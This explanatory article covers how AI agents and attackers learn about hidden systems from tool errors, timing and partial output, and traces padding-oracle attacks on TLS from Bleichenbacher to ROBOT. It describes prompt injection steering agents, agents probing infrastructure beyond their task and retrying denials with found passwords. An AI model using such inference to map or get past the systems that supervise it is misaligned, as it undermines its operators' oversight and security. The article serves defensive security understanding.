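# How AI agents and attackers infer hidden infrastructure from tool failures and errors

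## What is a failure signal, and what can it give away?

A failure signal is anything an observer can notice about a failed request to a computer system: the wording of the error, a numeric code, a delay, the absence of any reply, or output that breaks off partway. Programmers write error messages to help people fix problems, and a helpful message usually has to describe part of the system where the problem arose. Security researchers have studied this for decades because someone who cannot see inside a system can often learn a lot about it from how it fails. The subject matters again now that companies deploy AI agents, which are language models that work on a task by calling software tools in a loop and reading the results. Agents constantly run into failures and have to interpret them to get anything done. It is less clear how much they can learn this way about the machines around them,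 and what the people who run those machines should do about it.

### The agent loop, the harness and the sandbox

A language model only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in a harness, the software that runs the model and carries out its tool calls. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt that contains the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call. The harness runs each call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model gives a final answer. One request can lead to hundreds of calls. Each new prompt contains the whole of the previous one, so unless the harness has compressed the history, an error from the third call is still in the prompt at the thirtieth, and the agent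 can compare it with later failures.

The calls often run inside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what the code or the agent can reach. OpenAI's developer guide *Sandbox Agents* separates the sandbox, where the model's commands read files and open ports, from the harness, which handles approvals, audit logs and recovery. Developers can put both in one container, which is convenient for prototypes, but the agent's commands then run alongside the software that supervises it.

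An agent can learn some things about its surroundings without inferring them. Bolin notes that the Codex harness inserts a message listing the file permissions, the network access and the folders the agent may write to. The message covers only Codex's own command-line tool. Tools from outside servers enforce their own limits, so two similar-looking refusals in one session may come from different machines under different rules.

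### What comes back after a failed call

A tool result is the text an agent receives after a call, whether or not the call succeeds. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside tools, provides one standard format for tool results. Its chapter on tool calls, *Tools* (2026), sorts failures into two groups. Protocol errors are problems with the request itself, such as a call to a tool that does not exist. Tool execution errors occur while the tool is running, such as when an outside service fails or a date is out of range. The specification recommends that harnesses pass execution errors to the model so that it can correct itself, but only permits passing on protocol errors.

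The specification's sample error shows how easily an error message can reveal extra information. When an agent tries to book a flight for a past date, the reply is "Invalid departure date: must be in the future. Current date is 08/08/2025." The agent needed the first sentence, but the second also reveals the date on the server's clock.

Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a guide to one of the protocol's software kits, recommends adding a recovery hint, a suggestion of what to try next, to the error text. In its example, a request for a note that does not exist returns a list of the available notes. The kit also turns any exception the developer has not caught into a tool result containing the exception's message, so the model can receive text that a library's programmer wrote for other programmers.

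### The kinds of failure signal

Error text reveals more than any other kind of failure signal. It can confirm that something exists, identify the software involved, reveal a location such as a file path, or show which rule blocked the request. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* includes the sample error "ConnectionError: the weather service API is not available (HTTP 500)", which shows that the tool relies on a separate weather service and reaches it over HTTP.

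Codes are shorter, but their meanings are public. Anthropic's web search tool has one code for too many requests, another for exceeding the permitted number of searches and a third for an internal error, so the code alone shows which limit was reached or whether the tool itself failed. A code can also indicate how old the software is. Servers that follow the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol must not send the old code for "resource not found", so a server that still sends it is probably running an earlier version.

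Response time reveals information when a system does different amounts of work for different requests. For example, if a login service rejects unknown usernames immediately but takes longer for known ones because it checks the password, an attacker can tell which usernames exist even if the error message is always the same.

A missing reply is harder to interpret than an error message because it could result from overload, a filter, a wrong address or a broken cable. RFC 9110 (2022), the Internet Engineering Task Force's standard for HTTP, defines a status code for an overloaded server but notes that some servers may simply refuse the connection.

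Partial output causes a different problem because it can look like success. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) defines a silent failure as a call that appears to succeed but returns information that is incomplete or otherwise insufficient for the task, without adequate disclosure of the limitation. An agent may then conclude, for example, that a record does not exist because it was not in the half of the table that arrived.

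### Faults and denials

Any of these signals can come from a fault, which has a technical cause such as a broken service or a missing file, or from a denial, which comes from a rule that forbids the action. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) explains that the two call for different responses. A dropped connection should clear, so it makes sense to try again. If an error names a bad value, the agent should correct it. After a permission denial, the agent should stop calling the tool and tell the user.

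The boundary between faults and deliberate restrictions is less clear than the definitions suggest. *Same Error, Different Recovery* groups rate limits with dropped connections because both pass with time, but a rate limit is a rule that somebody set. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) counts a permission-denied error from the operating system's kernel among the faults an agent may meet, alongside a locked database and a truncated query result. The text of that error is the same whether an administrator set the file's permissions deliberately or by mistake.

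RFC 9110, an older standard, advises a program not to repeat a forbidden request automatically with the same credentials, but allows it to try again with different ones. For a person at a browser, that means logging in with another account they own, but for an agent, it could mean using any password it finds in a configuration file. In that case, it is much safer to follow the advice to stop and tell the user.

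### A worked example

Suppose an agent is writing a summary for an employee and has a tool that fetches documents by name from the company's archive. The agent requests a file called "merger plan". The tool can fail in four ways.

The first possible reply is "not found". From this, the agent can conclude that something received the request and answered it, but not that there is no merger plan. RFC 9110 defines the corresponding web code, 404, to mean that the server either found nothing or is unwilling to disclose that something exists. The code also doesn't indicate whether the absence is temporary. The agent may also have the wrong name.

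"Not permitted" looks more revealing. According to MDN's *403 Forbidden*, a reference page for web developers, this code means that the server understood the request and refused it, and owners who do not want to acknowledge that a resource exists may send 404 instead. So a refusal is some evidence that the merger plan exists. The strength of that evidence depends on the order of the archive's checks, which the agent can't tell from the refusal. If the archive looks up the file before checking permissions, only real files produce refusals. If it first applies a rule that blocks the whole folder, every name in that folder gets the same refusal, including names nobody ever used. A refusal that gives a reason also discloses the rule. MDN's sample refusal includes the message "Deleting users requires the 'admin' role", from which the reader learns that such a role exists and what it permits.

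If the call times out, the agent can be sure only that no answer arrived within some time limit. What else it can infer depends largely on where that limit was enforced. The web code 504 means that a gateway, a machine that relays requests, got no timely response from a server further back, so it shows that there is at least one more machine behind the one that answered. A bare "timed out" doesn't show this. Under the Model Context Protocol, the timeout can come from software on the agent's own side, and Codex's command-line tool takes a time limit as part of the call, so the agent may have set the limit itself. The agent would be guessing if it concluded that the archive is behind a firewall or that the file is very large.

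The last possibility is a truncated file, such as the opening pages of a plan that stops mid-sentence. This is the strongest evidence of the four on existence and access, because it shows that a file exists under that name and that the agent is allowed to read at least some of it. The agent should not infer that the archive is blocking access to the rest, since the tool may cap the length of its output, the harness may trim long results, the connection may have dropped, or somebody may have saved an unfinished draft.

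Each reply narrows the possibilities without settling on one, but the agent can learn more by comparing replies. Suppose that during the same task it asks for several other files, and the archive returns "not found" for all of them and "not permitted" only for the merger plan. This rules out the explanation that the archive refuses every request, and the agent now has much stronger evidence that the plan exists than it had after one reply.

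### CWE-209 and CWE-203

Security engineers have standard names for both problems, messages that contain too much information and revealing differences between messages. The names come from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a community-developed list of software and hardware flaws hosted by the research organisation MITRE.

MITRE's *CWE-209* covers error messages that include "sensitive information about its environment, users, or associated data". Its examples include a script that prints the location of its configuration file when the database connection fails, and a failed query that exposes the database's table and column names. MITRE distinguishes messages the program's own code constructs from those that come from its surroundings, such as the language interpreter. The second kind is harder to control because the programmer did not write the text and may never have seen it.

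MITRE's *CWE-203*, "observable discrepancy", describes a flaw that can occur even when no message contains sensitive information. A system behaves differently in different circumstances, and an unauthorised observer can see the difference, which exposes something relevant to security. The textbook case is a login page that answers "unknown username" to one attempt and "incorrect password" to another. The difference lets a stranger test which usernames are real, and a real username is half of what a login requires. MITRE's remedy is a single message for both cases. The entry has separate subclasses for discrepancies in responses, behaviour and timing, so a page with identical wording can still reveal which usernames are real if its response times differ.

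Three more terms describe how an observer can use such flaws. An *oracle* is a system whose replies to chosen inputs reveal something it keeps hidden. The login page is an oracle for whether a username exists. A *side channel* is an unintended source of information. NIST, the US standards institute, defines it in terms of an attacker inferring a secret from a program's non-functional characteristics, such as execution time or memory, or from physical effects such as power consumption. *Fingerprinting* means identifying software, hardware or a network from the distinctive way it responds. MITRE lists the case of a product that altered network error messages so unusually that the changes revealed its presence.

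The terms overlap because they describe different aspects of a leak. "Oracle" refers to the arrangement of question and answer, "side channel" to the route by which information escapes, and "fingerprinting" to the purpose of looking. A login page that leaks usernames through its wording is an oracle with no side channel in NIST's sense, because the wording is ordinary output. If the page leaks them through response time, it is an oracle that works through a side channel. MITRE uses "side channel" more loosely and puts observable discrepancies "at the root of side channel attacks" in general.

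### Three readers of the same signal

The value of a failure signal depends on who reads it. Traditionally, the reader is an outside attacker who sends requests to a public service and studies the replies. The attacker can choose inputs freely and repeat them, but sees only what the service returns to the public.

A second kind of attacker steers someone else's agent. The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) describes the basic method, indirect prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a tool's output redirect what the agent does next. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, point out that whoever controls a model's decisions can use its tools without finding any flaw in the tools' code. That agent may sit inside a company's network and receive detailed errors that the public service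 would never show, although the attacker still needs a way to get the findings out.

The third reader is an agent doing an ordinary task with nobody steering it. It has to diagnose failures, and *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* treats diagnosis and adaptation as part of handling a failed call. Yet the results can together reveal more than the task needed. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) formalizes this for private information. A user gives a harmless instruction, the agent chooses each call based on the results so far, and some subset of those results jointly supports a sensitive conclusion that the instruction never required, even though no party acts as an adversary. The paper's benchmark tests privacy using stored tool results rather than live calls, so it doesn't measure what agents learn about infrastructure. But the same structure applies there, since a file path from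 one error, a role name from another and a gateway code from a third together give a rough map of the system. This becomes probing when the agent makes calls to learn about the surrounding system rather than to advance the task directly.

These readers make it harder to follow MITRE's advice that messages should hold only details useful "to the intended audience and no one else". A tool error is intended for the agent, but if an attacker planted instructions in a document the agent read ten calls earlier, the agent is also the attacker's instrument when it reads the error.

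### Inference and exploitation

An attacker who learns that a system exists still needs a way to access it. In MITRE's configuration-file example, an error message reveals the file's location, but the attacker needs a second weakness to read the file, such as one that lets a request reach files outside its permitted folder. The attacker might then obtain the database credentials, which are useful only if the database accepts connections from where the attacker is. A defender can stop the attack at any of these steps, even after the file's location has leaked. Similarly, an agent that receives a 504 has evidence of a server behind the gateway, but the error doesn't give it a route to that server or permission to use it.

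The separation fails when the inferred information is itself the secret. MITRE's observed cases include a mail server that revealed a password in an error message, and a program that tried to parse a restricted file and printed its contents in the resulting error. Timing can also reveal a secret, though more slowly. If a password check compares one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, a guess with the correct first character takes slightly longer to fail. An attacker can use this difference to recover the password character by character. According to MITRE, even a sophisticated password takes a few hundred guesses.

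## How much information can failures carry?

The character-by-character password attack is fast because each reply concerns one character instead of the whole password. An eight-character password drawn from the 95 printable keyboard characters has about 6.6 quadrillion possible values, but an attacker who can confirm the characters one at a time needs at most 8 × 95 = 760 guesses. Quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security, measures such leaks by how many outcomes an observer can tell apart and how likely each one is.

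### The upper limit on a reply

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. A reply with k distinguishable outcomes carries at most log₂(k) bits, which is 1 bit for two outcomes, 2 for four and 3 for eight. A series of n such replies has at most kⁿ possible outcomes, so it carries at most n·log₂(k) bits.

*Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) proves that a reply with k possible outcomes can reveal at most log₂(k) bits about a secret. A reply can't reveal more than its own entropy, which is the average information gained by learning which outcome occurred. If the outcomes have probabilities p₁ to pₖ, the entropy is the sum of −p·log₂(p), which can't exceed log₂(k). A reply reaches this limit only if all k outcomes are equally likely and the secret alone determines which one occurs.

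The number k has to count every outcome the observer can distinguish. A login page with two error messages has two outcomes, but if each message can arrive quickly or slowly, it has four, and the limit rises from 1 bit to 2. For free text, the limit is so high that it hardly restricts anything. An error message of 200 printable characters could in principle carry about 1,300 bits.

Limiting how much information each reply reveals doesn't protect a secret if the attacker can keep sending queries. For example, a padding oracle reveals only whether a ciphertext's padding is valid, but an attacker can use many such replies to decrypt a whole message.

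Most replies carry much less than the limit because some outcomes are far more likely than others. In *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities*, Heusser and Malacaria (2010) calculate the leak from a program that checks a random 64-bit password. The program has two outcomes, so it would leak 1 bit, the limit, if both were equally likely. But almost every guess fails, so one guess leaks only about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits on average.

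Calculating the entropy of a real program is usually impractical because it requires working through every possible run. Heusser and Malacaria instead tested whether a program can produce more than a chosen number of distinguishable outputs, which is easier to determine. They applied the test to four reported leaks in the Linux kernel and proved that the official patches removed three of them.

### One unknown among 1,024

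Suppose a file is in one of 1,024 numbered folders and each folder is equally likely. Finding it takes log₂(1,024) = 10 bits. If each query tests whether the file is in the first half of the remaining folders, each reply carries 1 bit and ten replies are enough. If each query has four equally likely outcomes, each reply carries 2 bits, so five are enough.

The search is much slower if each query can test only one folder. The first test succeeds with probability 1/1,024, and its entropy is

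(1/1,024)·log₂(1,024) + (1,023/1,024)·log₂(1,024/1,023) ≈ 0.011 bits.

Finding the file by checking 1,024 folders one at a time takes about 512 tries on average. A success on the first try would give all 10 bits needed to locate it, but the far more likely failure gives only about 0.0014 bits because it eliminates just one folder. Each test gives more information as fewer folders remain, reaching a full bit when there are two left. After a hundred "not found" errors, an agent still has 924 folders to consider.

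### Choosing the next query

An attacker can often learn more by waiting for each reply before choosing the next query. *An information-theoretic model for adaptive side-channel attacks* (Köpf and Basin, 2007) represents such an attack as a tree. Each reply leads to a smaller set of possible keys, and the attacker's next query depends on which set remains.

Their small example has four possible keys, numbered 1 to 4, and three available queries. One query separates key 1 from the rest, another separates keys 1 and 2 from keys 3 and 4, and the last separates key 4 from the rest. The attacker starts with the query that splits the keys into pairs. If the key is 1 or 2, the attacker then uses the query that isolates key 1, and otherwise the one that isolates key 4. Two queries always identify the key this way, whereas an attacker who had to choose every query in advance would need all three to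 guarantee it.

Finding the best possible tree takes too much computation for realistic systems, so Köpf and Basin also use a greedy method that picks whichever query leaves the least uncertainty after the next reply. They tested the approach on simulated arithmetic circuits like those used in encryption, with keys of two to eight bits. In one experiment, a single timing measurement revealed more than the number of 1s in the key, and a second could reveal the rest. The method doesn't scale to real keys, which are far longer, because it has to list every possible key.

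Adapting can save far more than one query. Boreale and Pampaloni's *Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* describes a row of envelopes, one of which contains a secret while each of the others contains the number of the envelope with the secret. Someone who reads the first envelope needs to open at most one more, while someone who follows a fixed order may have to open nearly all of them. A recovery hint in an error message can have the same effect, because the agent can learn from one failed call which call will succeed.

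Boreale and Pampaloni also prove that, given unlimited queries, adaptive and fixed strategies can extract the same maximum amount of information, so adapting can affect only how quickly an attacker reaches it. If two secrets produce the same replies to every available query, no choice or order of queries can tell them apart.

### Average leakage and the chance of a correct guess

Entropy is an average, so it can hide a serious leak. Geoffrey Smith made this objection in 2009 and proposed measuring the attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try. The lectures *Quantitative Information Flow and Side Channels* (Bultan, 2021) compare two programs that show the problem. In both, the secret is a random 64-bit number. One program prints the entire secret if it is divisible by 8 and otherwise prints 1. The other always prints the last nine bits.

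The first program reveals the whole secret one time in eight. The second always leaves 55 bits unknown, so an attacker who sees its output has a chance of about 1 in 36 quadrillion of guessing them. Yet by Shannon entropy, the measure used so far, the second program leaks slightly more, 9 bits compared with about 8.2. Smith's measure, min-entropy leakage, is the logarithm of how many times the output multiplies the chance of a correct guess, and it is 61 bits for the first program and 9 for the second.

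Smith's measure is better for an attacker who gets one guess, as when a system locks an account after a wrong password, but it is less useful for comparing the early steps of a long search. In the folder example, testing one folder raises the chance of then naming the right one from 1/1,024 to 2/1,024. Splitting the folders in half raises it by the same amount, so the min-entropy measure gives one bit for both. After ten queries, however, an attacker who keeps splitting the folders has found the file, while one who tests them individually has only an 11/1,024 chance of naming the right folder.

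Malacaria (2011), in *Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow*, replied that Smith's comparison assumes that all secrets are equally likely, which isn't a property of either program. Malacaria instead compared programs by which secrets their outputs distinguish. If one program distinguishes every pair of secrets that another does, it leaks at least as much by Shannon entropy and gives at least as good a chance of guessing the secret in any number of tries, however likely each secret is. The measures can disagree about Smith's programs because each program distinguishes some pairs of secrets that the other doesn't. This result implies that replacing two error messages with one can't help an attacker by any of these measures, provided the change introduces no new difference elsewhere, such as in response time.

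*On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) describes g-leakage, a generalisation of Smith's measure that covers many kinds of attack besides a single exact guess. The log₂(k) limit still holds because, according to *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019), the maximum g-leakage never exceeds the maximum min-entropy leakage, which is at most log₂(k) for k outcomes. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) gives the same limit for its own measure of how much a side channel can improve an attacker's guesses.

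### Noise and repetition

The calculations so far mostly assume that the same query always gets the same reply. In practice, response times also depend on network traffic and server load, and a request can fail for reasons unrelated to its content. If a yes/no reply is wrong 10% of the time at random, it carries at most 0.53 bits instead of 1. Finding the file among 1,024 folders then takes at least about 19 replies instead of ten.

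Adding noise to the answers can also reduce a leak only slightly. In an example from Boreale and Pampaloni, an attacker tries to match a named patient to one of ten anonymous hospital records by asking two questions about that patient. The answers reveal 2.45 of the 3.32 bits needed. If the hospital randomly shifts the age it reports by up to a year in either direction, the leak falls only to 2.31 bits.

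An attacker can reduce noise in response times by averaging repeated measurements. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements, so the number needed to detect a timing gap grows with the square of the ratio of noise to gap. Suppose a system takes 1 millisecond longer to reject a known username than an unknown one, and individual response times have a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds. For the gap to be three times the random error in the difference between the two averages, the attacker needs 18 × (10/1)² = 1,800 measurements of each username. A gap of 0.1 milliseconds would require 180,000 of each.

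Random delays force a timing attack to take more measurements but don't remove the signal, so they are much more effective when the number of attempts is limited. Averaging the measurements works only if their errors are independent. If the server is busy the whole time an attacker is testing one username and idle during the next, the averages will differ because of server load rather than the usernames.

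### Reconstructing a system with memory

The folder in the example stays the same throughout the search, but many systems change state as someone uses them. A file service might refuse to read a document until the user has opened it, so the same request can fail and later succeed. An observer who wants to predict such a system has to work out its states and what moves it between them.

In 1987 Dana Angluin published L-star, an algorithm that does this for any system with a finite number of states. It has many applications in system design and verification, as Fisman notes in *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages*. The lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* define the two kinds of question the algorithm needs. In a membership query, the learner chooses a sequence of inputs and finds out whether the system accepts it. In an equivalence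 query, the learner proposes a complete model of the system and receives either confirmation or a counterexample, an input sequence on which the model is wrong.

The learner can't see the states, but it can compare how the system responds after different histories. In the file service, "read" fails at the start, succeeds after "open", and fails again after "open, close". Because the same request gets different replies, the system must be in a different state after "open" than at the start. After "open, close", it might be back in the starting state, and the learner treats the two as the same state until a further sequence of requests tells them apart.

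L-star keeps these results in a table, with a row for each history and a column for each continuation it has tried. Rows with identical entries count as one state. When the table also shows where each input leads from each state, the learner has a complete model and submits it as an equivalence query. A counterexample shows that the model treats different states as one, so the learner extends the table to separate them and submits a new model. Each corrected model has more states than the one before. If the real system has n states, the learner submits at most n − 1 wrong models, and the total number of queries grows only polynomially with n and the length of the longest counterexample.

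Ordinary servers don't answer equivalence queries, so testers instead run many trial sequences and look for a mismatch with the model. *Learnlib 10 Years Later* (2025) describes a widely used software library for automata learning that still follows Angluin's division between exploring the system and checking the model. Researchers have used the approach to map the behaviour of TLS software, which encrypts web connections.

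The trial sequences can miss a state. In almost any feasible set of tests, a service with an administrative mode that opens only after a 64-bit code behaves like a service without that mode. The learner also needs consistent replies and a way to reset the system. An agent working on a live service may have neither, because other people's requests can change the state between its calls.

### What the reader already knows

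The log₂(k) limit applies only to what a reply adds to the reader's knowledge. Prior knowledge can greatly reduce the number of replies needed.

Suppose the file is in one of the 1,024 folders, but the software's documentation names a default folder that half of all installations use, and the other 1,023 are equally likely. A reader who knows this tests the default folder first. That test yields one bit of information instead of 0.011, and half the time it ends the search. Otherwise, the reader needs up to ten more halving queries, so the search takes about 1 + ½ × 10 = 6 queries on average instead of ten. The difference is greater if the reader can test only one folder at a time, because half of all searches end after one try instead of taking hundreds.

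A language model trained on public documentation and source code already has much of this knowledge. An error code with 16 equally likely values carries only 4 bits, but if it identifies the software, the model may recall details that weren't in the reply, such as the default folders, the names of the configuration files and the meanings of other codes. Leakage theory often assumes that attackers have similar knowledge. Köpf and Basin assume that the attacker fully knows how the system works, and Boreale and Pampaloni assume that the attacker knows both the system's behaviour and how likely each secret is. These assumptions suit common public software better than a company's private tool, because even a model with broad training must first find out what the private tool's replies mean.

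Prior knowledge can also be wrong. In *Belief in Information Flow*, Clarkson, Myers and Schneider (2005) argue that a leak should be measured by how much closer it brings the attacker's beliefs to the truth. They use a password checker as an example. Suppose there are three possible passwords, and the attacker gives A a 98% chance and B and C 1% each, but the password is C. After trying A and failing, the attacker gives B and C a 50% chance each. The attacker's uncertainty has risen from 0.16 bits to 1 bit, even though the attacker's beliefs are now much closer to the truth.

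Hamadou, Palamidessi and Sassone extend Smith's measure to attackers whose background information may be inaccurate, misleading or outdated. A model's memory of a software package can be all three, for instance if the developers moved a default folder after the model's training data was collected. If the model checks the remembered folder and finds it empty, it needs one extra query, or 11 instead of 10 in the folder example. If it reports the remembered folder without checking, it will be wrong.

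## How did error replies come to expose encrypted data?

Encryption standards are public, so an attacker who intercepts an encrypted message usually knows the format its contents must have. Since 1998, researchers have repeatedly shown that an attacker can combine this knowledge with a server's error replies to decrypt messages without the key. Most of these attacks targeted SSL and its successor TLS, the protocols that protect web connections.

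### Bleichenbacher's million messages

In RSA encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with the server's public key, but only the server has the private key that decrypts it. In SSL, the browser could choose a random secret, encrypt it this way and send it to the server, and both sides then derived the session's keys from it. RSA works on numbers of a fixed size, so the browser first had to pad the secret to the right length. The PKCS #1 standard set the layout: a byte of value 0, a byte of value 2, at least eight random non-zero bytes, another 0 byte and then the secret.

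After decrypting a message, an SSL server checked its layout. If the layout was wrong, the server sent an error and closed the connection, so a sender could tell whether the layout was correct. In 1998, Bleichenbacher showed in *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* that this one bit of information per message was enough to decrypt an intercepted secret.

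The attack works because anyone can alter an RSA ciphertext so that it decrypts to a chosen multiple of the original number, even without knowing that number. The attacker sends the server many such altered messages. Nearly all of them decrypt to nonsense and produce an error, but occasionally a multiple happens to have the right layout and the server carries on. Suppose m is the secret number, s is the multiplier and n is the public number at which RSA arithmetic wraps around. If n is k bytes long, a success tells the attacker that

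2B ≤ ms mod n < 3B, where B = 2^(8(k−2)).

This rules out most values of m. Each further success rules out more, until only one value is left.

Bleichenbacher estimated that the attack needs about 2²⁰ messages, or roughly a million, for a 1,024-bit key. Nearly all of them are sent at the start because, on his cautious assumptions, only one random message in about 364,000 has the right layout, and the attacker needs about three of these. The attacker then knows enough to choose multipliers that are much more likely to succeed, so the rest of the attack takes only about 11,000 messages. In his experiments, which used an oracle he built himself, the attack took between 300,000 and 2 million messages.

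Cryptographers already knew that plain RSA was unsafe if an attacker could get chosen messages decrypted, but they often considered this a theoretical weakness because it seemed to require a system that returned full decryptions. Bleichenbacher's attack needed only an error message that real servers already sent. The attacker can't complete the connection, but the server reveals whether the decrypted message had the right layout before the connection fails.

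He also anticipated two problems with possible repairs. Adding a digital signature to the message doesn't help if the server sends different errors for a bad layout and a bad signature. Even if the errors are identical, a server that checks the signature only when the layout is right takes longer to reject messages with the right layout. Hal Finney examined three SSL servers at the time and found that only one checked everything correctly without leaking information through its errors.

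### Vaudenay's attack on padding

Once a session is under way, TLS encrypts the data with a faster kind of cipher. Many of these are block ciphers, which work on blocks of a fixed size, such as 8 bytes. The end of a message usually doesn't fill a whole block, so the sender pads it. In a common scheme, the sender fills each empty byte with the number of empty bytes, so three empty bytes become 3, 3 and 3. The receiver decrypts the message and checks that the padding follows this pattern.

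In 2002, Vaudenay showed in *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* that an attacker can use a server to decrypt messages if the server reveals whether the padding is valid. The attack applies to CBC, a widely used method of linking blocks in which the receiver combines each decrypted block with the previous ciphertext block. If an attacker changes one byte of that previous block, the corresponding byte of the decrypted text changes predictably, although the attacker can't see the result.

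A byte has only 256 possible values, so one of 256 changes must turn the last byte into a 1, which is valid padding. The server's reply shows which change worked, and the attacker can calculate the original byte from that change. The attacker then works backward through the block in the same way, one byte at a time. Each byte takes at most 256 tries and 128 on average, apart from an occasional extra query to rule out a coincidence.

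An 8-byte block therefore takes about 1,024 tries on average and 2,048 at most. Guessing the whole block at once would involve 256⁸ possibilities, or about 18 quintillion. As in the character-by-character password attack, far fewer tries are needed because the attacker can use the server's replies to confirm each byte separately. A stronger cipher wouldn't help, since the attacker relies on the server to do the decryption.

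TLS had a defence against tampering that should have stopped this: each message carried a message authentication code (MAC), a kind of checksum that only someone with the key can compute. But TLS computed the MAC before adding the padding, so the MAC didn't cover the padding, and the receiver had to process the padding before it could check the MAC. SSH2, a protocol for remote logins, computed its optional MAC over the padded message, so a receiver using the MAC could reject an altered message before looking at the padding.

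The danger also depended on what each protocol did after a failure. WTLS, a version of TLS for mobile phones, sent its padding errors unencrypted and usually kept the session open, which made it an almost ideal oracle. Vaudenay called TLS a "bomb oracle" because it ended the session after the first error. An attacker with one try had only a 1 in 256 chance of learning a single byte. IPsec, which many companies use for private networks, discarded badly padded messages and logged the failure. Vaudenay thought an attacker might still get one bit from the receiver's silence or from the reaction of whoever read the log.

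### Identical errors and the return of the signal

TLS 1.0, published in 1999, tried to block Bleichenbacher's attack by making every failure look the same. If the decrypted message has the wrong layout, the server makes up a random secret and continues with that. The connection fails at a later step whether or not the layout was right, because the attacker doesn't know the secret in either case. *Return Of Bleichenbacher's Oracle Threat (ROBOT)* (Böck, Somorovsky and Young, 2018) describes how this repair became more complicated over time. TLS 1.0 didn't clearly specify what a server should do if the decrypted secret contained the wrong version number, and in 2003 Klíma, Pokorný and Rosa used this gap to build a new oracle. TLS 1.1 and 1.2 added further instructions.

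Developers of the main TLS implementations similarly replaced TLS 1.0's separate errors for bad padding and a bad MAC with a single error. The code of OpenSSL (2003), a widely used encryption library, included a comment warning against revealing which error had occurred, because an attacker might see it, for example in a log file.

This code still leaked the difference through its response times. OpenSSL stopped when it found bad padding, but went on to compute the MAC if the padding was valid. *Password Interception in a SSL/TLS Channel* (Canvel, Hiltgen and colleagues, 2003) used the longest messages TLS allowed, because a MAC takes longer to compute over more data. On a local network with a firewall between the attacker and the server, the error arrived after an average of 21.57 milliseconds if the padding was bad and 23.63 milliseconds if it was valid. Individual times varied by about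 as much as this 2-millisecond gap, so the attack had to combine several measurements.

TLS also ends the session after an error and uses new keys for the next one, so they attacked a password that an email program sends every time it connects. Microsoft's Outlook Express checked for mail every five minutes by default and logged in separately for each folder, so a user with five folders gave them 60 sessions an hour. The program kept reconnecting despite the errors.

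An attacker would need about 4,239 sessions for a 50% chance of recovering a random 8-byte password. With a dictionary of 712,786 eight-character words, the same chance took only 166 sessions, or about half an hour if Outlook checked for mail every minute. The dictionary cut the number of sessions by a factor of about 25 without changing what the server leaked.

### Lucky Thirteen

The TLS 1.1 and 1.2 standards recommended computing a MAC even when the padding was bad, so that padding and MAC failures would take about the same time. With bad padding, the server can't determine where the message ends, so the standards recommended treating the message as if it had no padding. This left a small timing difference, which the standards described as "not believed to be large enough to be exploitable".

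In 2013, AlFardan and Paterson's *Lucky Thirteen* exploited a small timing difference in MAC computation. A MAC processes data in chunks, and for certain message lengths, a message with at least two bytes of valid padding needs one chunk fewer than other messages. This saves a few hundred processor clock cycles, less than a microsecond on a modern machine. The attack is named after the 13 bytes of header data that the MAC includes, which help create the difference in the number of chunks.

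Because the signal was so small, an attacker on the same local network as the server needed about 2²³ (8.4 million) sessions to recover one block of text. If the text used base64, an encoding with only 64 possible characters, this fell to about 524,000. AlFardan and Paterson said that the attack in this form posed no significant danger to ordinary users of TLS. They considered it fully practical against DTLS, a related protocol for uses such as voice calls and games, because a DTLS session can continue after an error, which lets an attacker make all the attempts in one session.

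Lucky Thirteen also showed the limits of a security proof. Paterson, Ristenpart and Shrimpton had proved in 2011 that the TLS encryption method was secure as long as an attacker couldn't tell why a decryption had failed. The proof was correct, but the software in use didn't meet this condition.

To remove the timing difference completely, developers had to write code that takes the same time whatever the padding contains. *Scalable Scanning and Automatic Classification of TLS Padding Oracle Vulnerabilities* (Merget, Somorovsky and colleagues, 2019) describes two attempts that went wrong. OpenSSL's fix contained a bug that made the server send two different error messages, a more serious leak than the one it replaced. Amazon's developers knew about Lucky Thirteen when they wrote their TLS library, s2n. They designed it to run in constant time and added random delays in case that failed, but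 researchers still found variants of the attack that worked, even though the code had been formally verified.

### ROBOT finds the 1998 flaw again

In 2017, Böck, Somorovsky and Young tested whether major websites were still vulnerable to Bleichenbacher's original attack. They found the flaw on 27 of the 100 most popular domains, including Facebook and PayPal, and on about 2.8% of the top million. They described the counts as rough estimates, partly because some owners had already started repairing their servers.

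Böck and colleagues' scanner sent each server one correctly formatted message and four with different faults, then looked for any difference in the responses. Earlier tests had concentrated on error codes and timing. Böck's team also watched what happened to the connection and found servers that always used the same error code but still revealed whether a message was valid. Some devices made by F5, a networking company, sent the error once for a valid message and twice for an invalid one. Citrix devices let the connection time out after an invalid message, and others reset it.

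Facebook's servers had two such flaws. After the company fixed the first, the researchers found the second by sending only part of the usual sequence of messages. The server waited for the rest if the decryption had succeeded, but closed the connection after certain padding errors. Facebook fixed each flaw within a week of hearing about it. The researchers had also used the first flaw to sign a test message with Facebook's private key. The attack can therefore forge signatures as well as decrypt messages, though it doesn't reveal the key itself.

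About three quarters of the vulnerable hosts behaved like F5 devices. These are common at large companies, which helps to explain why the flaw was so much more frequent among the top 100 domains. Most smaller sites were probably safe because OpenSSL, the most widely used TLS library, had implemented the fix correctly. One of Facebook's flaws came from changes it had made to its own version of OpenSSL.

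Böck and colleagues concluded that the designers of TLS should have abandoned the old RSA padding format in 1998. Instead, the designers kept it for compatibility and added instructions for hiding padding failures, which grew longer with each new version of the standard. Several vendors still got these instructions wrong nearly twenty years later, which supports the criticism.

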